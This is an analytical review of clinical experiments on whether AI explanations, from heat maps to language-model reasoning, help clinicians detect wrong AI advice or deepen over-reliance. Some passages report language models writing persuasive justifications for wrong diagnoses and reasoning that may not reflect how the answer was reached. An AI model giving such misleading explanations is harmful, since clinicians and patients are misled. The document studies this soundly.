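*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. They read each patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see AI predictions with heat maps and 231 to see predictions alone.

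Each clinician had nine cases. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, the first two came without AI, to measure unaided accuracy, the next six came with AI predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan press report *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps coloured bones, where low density is a sign of age, and left the lungs blank. These maps appear to have been faithful to the model, and they gave clinicians a strong reason to reject its advice.

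Without the AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0 per cent of their judgements (95 per cent interval 68.3 to 77.8, roughly the range of true values that fit the data). The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction alone | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
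| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Since clinicians made three judgements per patient, a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake for every three patients.

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues put the difference at 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps might therefore have lowered accuracy by almost three more points, or restored nearly two-thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased model. Even in the best case, clinicians would have stayed about four points below their unaided accuracy. This is good evidence that the heat maps did not make the biased model safe, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

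The heat maps' benefit with the standard model, 1.5 points (4.4 − 2.9), is just as uncertain. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true figure between −2 and 5. Most of the 4.4-point gain came from the prediction, so quoting that figure alone overstates the heat maps' benefit.

The biased predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have, which lowered specificity (the share of patients without a disease who are correctly judged not to have it). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the biased heat maps obvious on purpose and expected participants to notice them. Perhaps many clinicians never looked at the maps. Others may have seen the coloured bones and blamed the heat-map method instead of the model, which is reasonable given how often such maps miss the disease. Diagnostic accuracy would fall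 in either case, so it can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and they treat patients rather than interpret X-rays for a living, so radiologists might have done better. The two unaided cases always came first, so differences between the cases or growing tiredness could have affected the changes from baseline, but not the comparison between people who did and did not see heat maps, since both groups followed the same order.

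### Feature lists and antidepressants

A psychiatrist choosing an antidepressant has no image to check, and several drugs may be reasonable for the same patient. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues ran an online experiment in August 2019 with 220 American prescribers, 195 of them psychiatrists. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves to control when the advice was wrong. Each prescriber worked through 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios had no advice, eight had good advice and four had bad advice. For example, the bad advice for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure was venlafaxine, a less preferred choice for such patients under guidelines.

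Some recommendations came without an explanation. A second group came with a feature list showing four aspects of the patient's history, and a third with two experts' rules of thumb for prescribing, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. A fourth group came with a placebo explanation, a sentence that mentioned only the patient's diagnosis codes. The placebo can show whether people respond to what an explanation contains or merely to its presence.

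Five specialists had rated each of 24 drugs for every patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A prescriber's score was the specialists' most common rating for the drug she picked. Without any advice, prescribers scored 0.357 on average.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
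| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Jacobs and colleagues compared clinicians' scores under each kind of wrong advice with their unaided scores, and found a significant drop only when the wrong advice came with a feature list. They conclude that explanations failed to correct over-reliance and can make it worse. The results support the first claim better than the second. If the list added harm, clinicians should score lower when wrong advice comes with a list than when it comes without one, but the intervals for those two scores overlap heavily (0.214 to 0.310 with a list, 0.250 to 0.345 without). A rough calculation puts the harm from the list between −0.03 and 0.10, so it may have been zero.

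The prescribers also followed little of the advice, so an explanation had few chances to mislead them. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself, but prescribers who received its correct advice averaged 0.384. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent among those with no familiarity. Prescribers could also choose from four reasonable alternatives shown on the same screen as the top recommendation.

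The unaided score raises another doubt because it is below the 0.5 that the specialists gave to a merely fair choice. Either experienced psychiatrists often choose badly, or many of them don't share the preferences of the five specialists, who were all from the north-eastern United States. Some apparent under-reliance on good advice may therefore be ordinary professional disagreement, which a study of clinician autonomy should not count as an error.

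### Feature lists and doses in intensive care

In intensive care, doctors agree even less about the right answer. Patients with severe sepsis need fluids and often vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but doctors differ widely on how much of each to give. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how much AI advice changed doctors' prescriptions, without scoring the prescriptions as right or wrong.

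In one experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients, four of them for practice. The doctors always saw the clinical data, and for some patients they also saw the doses that earlier doctors had given to similar patients, the dose an AI system recommended, or the AI's dose with a feature list. The researchers arranged the cases so that different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions.

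The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system published in 2018. It learned from 17,083 patients in a database of admissions to Boston intensive-care units between 2001 and 2012, so its advice reflects fairly old practice. The program sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The feature list named the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the assigned group. A doctor could learn from the list why the program put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should receive that dose, which she would need to know before prescribing it.

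| Information added | Average shift in fluid dose | Average shift in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour | 0.04 µg/kg per minute |
| AI's dose | 90 ml per hour | 0.05 µg/kg per minute |
| AI's dose with feature list | 85 ml per hour | 0.05 µg/kg per minute |

The AI's recommendation clearly influenced the doctors. The effect of the feature list, which is the difference between the last two rows, was −5 ml of fluid per hour and zero for vasopressors. This is trivial given how much the doctors varied. Some participants said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. On average, both junior and senior doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5.

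Those ratings bore no relation to how closely a doctor's dose matched the AI's. Nagendran and colleagues reasonably question using clinicians' opinions of an explanation to measure its effect. Their own measure captures how much the AI influenced a doctor's dose, but not whether the change made the treatment better or worse, so the study gives no estimate of over-reliance. It is evidence against the idea that a feature list of this type makes advice much more persuasive.

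### Gains that came mostly from the prediction

The same pattern appeared among neurosurgeons grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), summarises the experiment, which Jin, Fatehi and colleagues published in 2024. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans, first unaided, then with the AI's prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5, 87.7 and 88.5 per cent. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. The heat map added the other 0.8, about one more correct scan for every five surgeons, which was not statistically significant. When the heat map prompted a surgeon to change an answer, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

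Studies in which all the advice is correct can show a benefit but cannot detect over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians eight X-rays with accurate advice, either with or without marks showing where the abnormality was. The marks improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not experts at the task, but not those of the experts. Presumably they helped the non-experts by showing them where to look. Marks in the wrong place might mislead the same physicians, but the experiment did not test this.

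An experiment on strep throat, a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics, had the same problem and several others. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, recruited 121 clinicians who see patients remotely. Each judged four cases using the Modified Centor Score, a standard sum of points for age, fever, cough and other signs, and then four more using a mock-up of an AI system that analysed a smartphone photo of the throat. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see the AI's answer alongside either its accuracy statistics, bars showing how much redness, pus and other features contributed, or photos of similar and contrasting throats.

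The clinicians were more accurate with the AI than with the Centor score. But the AI was right every time, and nobody saw its answers without supporting information, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The comparison also favoured the AI because its screen gave a definite positive or negative answer, while the Centor screen showed only an 11 to 17 per cent likelihood of strep even for patients who had it. A clinician who took that number literally would have answered "negative" every time.

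The clinicians agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score, but they reported trusting the AI less and asked for more tests in person. A study that counted only agreement would have missed this caution, which seems sensible for an unfamiliar tool whose accuracy they had no way to check.

### Faulty reasons for the same advice

Jabbour's team gave clinicians wrong advice with a heat map that exposed the fault. An experiment on insulin doses did the opposite, attaching nonsensical explanations to a working model's advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists up to ten factors behind each dose. It uses a method related to the Shapley value that also scores pairs of inputs, so the list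 can include the joint effect of blood sugar and an earlier insulin dose as a separate item.

Eight clinicians, four of whom had no more than three years' experience, chose doses for 40 patients three times, at least a week apart. They worked first without help, then with the AI's dose, and finally with both the dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

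| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the panel's dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Clinicians' confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

He and colleagues found that the dose alone reduced the error by 0.13 units and the explanation by another 0.12, but the second reduction was not significant. They stress that only the explained advice was significantly better than no AI, and suggest that explanations may be indispensable in some settings, which their figures don't show. The conditions also always came in the same order, so clinicians were seeing each patient for the third time when the explanation appeared. Confidence rose at every step, including among the senior clinicians, whose accuracy barely changed.

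For 10 cases, the researchers then replaced the real explanation with a faulty one without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their contributions, and experts checked that the result made no medical sense. The benefit of the explained advice shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for the junior clinicians. Because the researchers had changed only the explanations, this suggests that at least some clinicians read them and took them seriously.

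It is less clear whether the clinicians reacted badly, because the researchers measured benefit with an index that combines accuracy and confidence. A clinician who reads a nonsensical explanation ought to become less confident, so part of the fall in the index could reflect good judgement. The paper shows the result in a chart, but the text doesn't give separate figures for accuracy. The experiment had only eight clinicians and ten cases, so it is useful only as a pilot.

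The system's normal explanations have a less obvious problem, which is that making them more plausible may have made them less faithful to the network that calculates the dose. After specialists reviewed early versions, the engineers added constraints to make the lists agree with medical knowledge. In one case, the original list showed a patient's rising blood sugar and recent insulin dose jointly lowering the recommended dose, and the constraint turned this into an increase. The share of items that specialists judged entirely correct rose from 52.5 to 74.3 per cent, but the constraints applied to the explanation method and not to the network. If the network had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the corrected list would hide a fault that the original would have exposed.

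### The quality of the imaging studies

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They rated only 8 of the studies as having a low risk of bias (their three risk categories add up to 52, so one count must be slightly wrong). Two-thirds of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the rating scheme automatically classed any study with fewer than ten as high-risk.

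Not all of the eight "low risk" studies tested how explanations affect decisions. One surveyed 97 clinicians about Grad-CAM without measuring their diagnoses. Another is the review's strongest evidence for explanations that show how an image would have to change to get a different diagnosis, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. The review describes only two of the eight as comparing AI alone with AI plus an explanation. One is the study of neurosurgeons, and in the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases and became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

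The results also depend on what researchers chose to measure.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

The figure of 23 for decisions is too high. The review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as a positive result, although nearly all of it came before they saw a heat map. The last row matters most for clinicians' own judgement, but it has the fewest studies. In one of the six, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86 per cent of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. The two positive results came from studies with 10 and 16 participants, both designed to make readers compare alternatives. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis,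 and the other showed similar past cases. These designs deserve larger trials, but 26 readers are too few to guide the choice of hospital software.

The review left out some of the most relevant work. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is not among the 51, so the review's claim that the field lacks randomised controlled trials needs some qualification. It also excluded an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 mammogram decisions because the explanations were designed by hand. That experiment's results agree with Jabbour's, since neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

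### What vignette experiments leave out

A vignette fixes the evidence in advance. Mrs Hale's doctor could respond to a doubtful explanation by examining her abdomen, repeating the lactate test or checking on her again after an hour. A participant in an online experiment cannot do any of these. If an explanation helps mainly by sending doctors back to the patient, a vignette experiment will make it look useless. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their study, where doctors could not see how a patient responded to treatment before choosing the next dose.

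Researchers also decide how often the advice is wrong, and the overall verdict on a system depends on that choice. Half of the AI cases in Jabbour's experiment came from a biased model. If q is the share of cases with biased advice, then

average change in accuracy = (1 − q) × gain from standard advice − q × loss from biased advice.

With q at 50 per cent, the AI lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points without heat maps and 2.4 with them. By the same estimates, the AI would do more harm than good once q passed 20 per cent without heat maps, or 33 per cent with them. The difference between those thresholds could be due to chance. The formula also assumes that clinicians behave the same way at any error rate, but people who almost never see an error may stop looking for them.

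The age of the systems matters for the same reason. The AI Clinician dates from 2018, Jacobs's simulated recommendations from 2019, and Jabbour's data from 2022 and early 2023. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. But the researchers in the last two studies introduced the errors deliberately, so better models would affect how often clinicians encounter such errors more than how they respond to them. The explanation methods have changed less. Grad-CAM, from 2016, was still the most common method in the 2026 review, appearing in 20 of the 51 studies.

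Participants usually use the system once, for less than an hour, so they cannot learn where it tends to fail. Jacobs's team deliberately prevented this learning by labelling each recommendation as coming from a different model. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether they got better at judging the advice, grew tired of reading explanations or lost skills.

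These experiments hardly test a clinician's authority, because participants can override the advice without consequences. Acting out the case is more lifelike. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation in which doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46 per cent) after seeing the AI's recommendations, some of which were deliberately unsafe. Such simulations recreate some of the pressure of a ward, but a doctor who accepts a dangerous dose still harms no real patient.

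## Experiments with written explanations from language models

A written explanation can state what a clinician would have to work out from a heat map, so it could help her more when the AI's advice is right and mislead her more when it is wrong. Four experiments with language models have tested this, and their main results conflict. Written explanations improved radiologists' accuracy in one experiment and made no clear difference to primary care physicians in another. In a third, they helped medical students when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong. In the fourth, also with students, the explanations only did harm.

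### Choosing a drug with GPT-4o

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same advice with and without an explanation on 257 students in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 questions from a bank used in Chinese medical examinations, choosing one of five drugs for a patient each time. One patient, a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood), needed a drug to lower his blood fats. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had answered 73.4 per cent of the bank's 817 questions correctly. The students averaged 61.7 per cent on ten similar questions without help.

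The students divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw the AI's advice, and then divided the points again. The researchers paid them by a rule that rewards honest probabilities:

payment = 2 − Σ_j (p_j − x_j)² yuan,

where p_j is the probability the student gives to drug j, and x_j is 1 for the right drug and 0 for the others. A student who put 70 per cent on the right drug and 30 per cent on a wrong one earned 2 − (0.3² + 0.3²) = 1.82 yuan. One who put everything on a wrong drug earned nothing. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means the average probability that students gave to the right drug.

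About half the students, chosen by drawing cards, saw only GPT-4o's recommendation. The others also saw a paragraph of reasoning.

| | Recommendation alone | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Since the AI was right in about 73 per cent of cases, the net effect was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, a gain of about 3.3 points. If b is the benefit of an explanation when the AI is right and h is the harm when it is wrong, explanations help on balance as long as the AI is right more often than

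h / (b + h) = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44.

These explanations would be harmful overall if the AI was right less than 44 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that b and h stay the same however accurate the AI is, but students who kept meeting bad advice would probably start to discount it. The estimates of b and h are also uncertain. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the same study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives a benefit of 4.3 points and a harm of 4.6, which would put the break-even point at 52 per cent.

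### A push towards whatever the AI recommends

Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a modified version of Bayes' rule, in which an explanation multiplies the weight of a recommendation:

new odds = old odds × weight of the recommendation × weight of the explanation.

Suppose a student gives a drug a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time and its errors fall equally on the other four drugs, the recommendation should multiply those odds by 0.73 / (0.27/4), or about 10.8. The odds rise to 2.7 to 1, a 73 per cent chance. If a well-written explanation doubles that multiplier, the student ends at 84 per cent. The explanation has the same effect when the drug is wrong, provided that GPT-4o defends wrong answers equally well. Khanna and colleagues assumed this and did not measure it, but their results are consistent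 with it. When the AI was wrong, students' confidence also rose, from 0.840 without an explanation to 0.886 with one, on an index that runs from 0.2 for an even spread of points to 1 for certainty.

Results differed greatly between students who had the right answer before they saw the advice and students who did not, which the averages don't show. For each group, the table shows the final probability students gave the right drug, without and then with an explanation, and a break-even point calculated as before.

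| Student's first answer | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 96.2% → 96.8% | 35.7% → 21.3% | 96% |
| Wrong | 74.6% → 88.4% | 4.9% → 3.6% | 9% |

Students who had already found the right drug had almost nothing to gain from the explanation and much to lose. The AI would have to be right about 96 per cent of the time for explanations to benefit them overall. Students who had started with the wrong drug would benefit even if the AI were usually wrong. Students taking the test do not know which group they are in, so they cannot use these figures to decide whether to read the explanation. The figures show that the overall gain came from correcting students who were wrong, although the explanations also misled some who had judged the case correctly by themselves.

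In an experiment with 111 students, Teng and colleagues (2026) similarly found that misleading explanations did harm and correct ones did not help. One would expect this if most of the students, like those in the first row of the table, could already recognise correct advice without an explanation.

Khanna's team also tested a common remedy, showing how uncertain the AI is. Some students saw a single recommendation and others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70 and 30 per cent. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw one drug. The researchers conclude that probabilities make the harm worse, but the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. After wrong advice with an explanation, students also still gave the right drug more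 weight if they saw probabilities (11.6 per cent) than if they saw a single drug (7.3 per cent).

The policy conclusions are weaker still. Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations only to less competent doctors, because competent students with low confidence lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and 0.7 overall. The overall estimate is so uncertain that the true effect might be a gain of two or three points. They also value explanations for everyone at $1.82 billion a year, based on a gain of 3.3 points, 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses and $11,000 per error. Those inputs give about $180 billion, and both figures depend on qualified doctors responding like students answering exam questions.

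### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

Experienced doctors might be better at checking an explanation against what they know. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with different amounts of medical knowledge. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under another title. In the preprint's first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs of moles showed melanoma. In the second, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for a photograph of a skin condition, which might be any of 34 diseases. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

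Each participant judged 12 images, and an image network supplied a prediction for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the prediction and its confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a paragraph written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Like the paragraph about Mrs Hale, GPT-4V's text justified a prediction that a different program had made.

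The lay people were right 69.7 per cent of the time without help. The network was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. The table shows how much each form of advice changed the lay people's accuracy.

| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
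| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The four forms come in the same order in both columns, so those that helped more when the advice was right also did more harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if the forms differed mainly in how persuasive they were. Compared with the prediction alone, the paragraph added 4.8 points when the network was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. By the earlier formula, the paragraph breaks even if the network is right about 58 per cent of the time. The network was right 83 per cent of the time, so lay people gained overall.

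They were also poor judges of the text. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as low in quality still raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than low-quality heat maps did. In one case the network misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's paragraph supported the mistake by describing the two halves of the mole as mismatched, although a lay reader can see some asymmetry in almost any mole.

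### Did expertise protect the physicians?

Without help, the physicians' first listed diagnosis was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, with a gain of 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 when it came with a written explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation. This is true of the averages, but the difference of 8.1 points could easily be due to chance (P = 0.268). The data are compatible with an explanation having any effect from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

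Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any of the four groups. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall" against the AI's mistakes, but the physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5 per cent, which left little room for it to fall. The 153 physicians saw about 2.5 wrong predictions each, or roughly 380 in total. If their unaided accuracy on those images was also 11.5 per cent, they began with the right answer in about 44 cases, or 11 for each form of advice. That is too few to show whether one form of explanation overturned more correct answers than another. Accuracy also misses cases in which a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, because her score stayed the same.

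The physicians also made limited use of the network's correct predictions. The network was right about 79 per cent of the time, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about 33 per cent of cases after they saw its predictions. The share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16 to about 60 per cent, so many physicians seem to have listed the AI's answer second or third. Their apparent skill at rejecting the AI's errors may therefore have been partly a general reluctance to put its answer first.

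The medical students provide better evidence that expertise matters, because they did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations also appeared to help physicians judge their own accuracy. Without AI, physicians' confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.08). With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. A physician who doubts the diagnoses she is more likely to get wrong has a reason to examine the patient again or ask a dermatologist, though she could do neither in this experiment.

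### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half the participants in each experiment made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice and could then revise it. The other half saw the advice with the image, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy, which was two points lower for physicians who saw the advice first, with an interval from 9.1 points lower to 5 points higher.

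Xu and colleagues found more deference when participants saw the AI first. They counted people as fully deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Among lay participants, seeing the AI first raised the share who were fully deferential by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group with written explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, concludes that doctors can catch AI errors only if they think for themselves first.

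The evidence for that is weak. Dividing 153 physicians among four forms of advice and two orders leaves about 19 in each group, so an increase of 19 percentage points is three or four people. The definition of deference is also poorly suited to a task this hard. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and had an 11.5 per cent chance of being right on each image, would miss both of two images with wrong advice 78 per cent of the time (0.885²) and so count as fully deferential.

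Research on diagnostic software also gives a reason to show the advice early. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite work in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect if they saw them afterwards. Both findings may be right. A doctor who has already settled on an answer is harder to persuade, so she is less likely to abandon a correct answer but also less likely to fix a wrong one. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment, who always answered before seeing the advice, mostly kept their first answer whether it was right or wrong.

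### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues' own experiment is the best evidence for written explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

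Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong.

But GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it produced the reasoning, getting 16 of the 20 cases right compared with 15 when it gave a short answer. A radiologist who copied every diagnosis would therefore have scored five percentage points higher with the reasoning, even without reading it. Spitzer and colleagues report separately how often radiologists followed advice with sound explanations and advice with faulty ones. Averaging these figures, weighted by the number of cases, gives a simpler comparison.

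| | Short answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which GPT-4 was right | 75% | 80% |
| Right advice that radiologists followed | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Wrong advice that radiologists followed | 28.3% | 30.4% |

The radiologists did not reject wrong advice more often when they could read the reasoning. In cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were faulty, the rates were almost identical, at 30.6 and 30.4 per cent. The radiologists' ability to tell right advice from wrong barely improved, by 1.4 points ((92.4 − 88.9) − (30.4 − 28.3)).

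The whole gap between the two groups comes from cases where GPT-4's advice was right (0.80 × 92.4 − 0.75 × 88.9 = 7.2 points). About 4.4 of those points come from GPT-4 getting one more case right, and 2.8 from the radiologists following right advice slightly more often. The second effect is a real benefit if the reasoning caused it, but it is much smaller than the headline figure and is different from catching errors.

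In one of two attempts to remove the difference in GPT-4's accuracy between the three formats, Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which its diagnosis and explanation were right in all three or wrong in all three. In these cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6 per cent with the short answer, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The reported percentages fit just 8 cases, and such high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in all or nearly all of them. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest benefit, and it had little chance of showing whether the reasoning helped radiologists reject GPT-4's errors.

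They also used a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained (P = 0.016). This favours the explanations, but GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and adjusting for correctness does not account for how easy each mistake was to spot. The short answers also contained some explanation. They averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step reasoning, and some restated the facts of the case.

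The list of five diagnoses did worst of the three formats. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63 per cent of judgements where the explanation was correct and 80 per cent where it was faulty. This may be surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, which discourages readers from thinking of a sixth.

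Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) would prefer that clinicians never saw a model's step-by-step reasoning. Their position paper, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argues that such reasoning resembles human thought and encourages people to treat the program as an authority, although the steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. The paper contains no experiment. Spitzer's figures give this concern little support among specialists, because step-by-step reasoning barely changed how often radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses.

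### Tools, sources and chatbots

Newer "agentic" models can search the literature, run a clinical calculator or analyse part of an image before they answer, and show the user what they found. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. With its tools switched off, OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine, the usual first drug. With its tools on, it looked up a guideline, found that adenosine can cause dangerous narrowing of the airways in people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor can open that guideline and check it against her patient, which she cannot do with a model's account of its own reasoning.

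Three physicians compared the outputs for 315 cases without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 84.1 per cent of cases. They also ranked three systems' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and put the agentic model first in 48.9 per cent of cases, o3 without tools in 32.1 per cent and the older GPT-4o in 19.0 per cent.

These rankings show what the physicians preferred, not what they would have done with a patient. Yan and colleagues report that some over-reliance on wrong answers remained, which they counted whenever a physician ranked a wrong answer first. But the physicians had to rank the three answers without ties, so one came first even if all three were wrong. They also did not record their own diagnosis beforehand. An experiment that gave doctors right and wrong advice, with and without the retrieved sources,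 would show whether they use the sources to catch errors.

The layout of an explanation can also affect how much doctors trust it without affecting their decisions. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a prototype medical chatbot. The chatbot explained each suggestion in a pop-up window, as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with key words highlighted. The doctors rated their trust at 4.17 out of 5 with highlighted text and 3.02 with tables, but their accuracy was similar in all four formats, between 95.5 and 97.3 per cent. They took longest with flowcharts, at 106 seconds per case, compared with 88 with tables.

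The cases were too easy to reveal much about accuracy. The doctors chose from three diagnoses and still got 95.5 per cent right when the researchers made the chatbot less reliable. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether having one helped. The doctors spent 102 seconds per case with the less reliable chatbot and 88 with the more reliable one, which suggests that doctors slow down when they have reason to.

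### Why the results differ

The four main experiments used different measures, so their headline figures are hard to compare. Setting out what written explanations added to advice with little or no explanation makes the experiments easier to compare.

| Experiment | Participants | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | Accuracy 6.3 points higher | Accuracy 4.9 points lower |
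| Teng and colleagues | 111 students | No benefit | Harm |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Accuracy 4.8 points higher | Accuracy 6.5 points lower |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | No clear benefit | Little change, but little room for any |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Followed 3.5 points more often | Followed 2.1 points more often |

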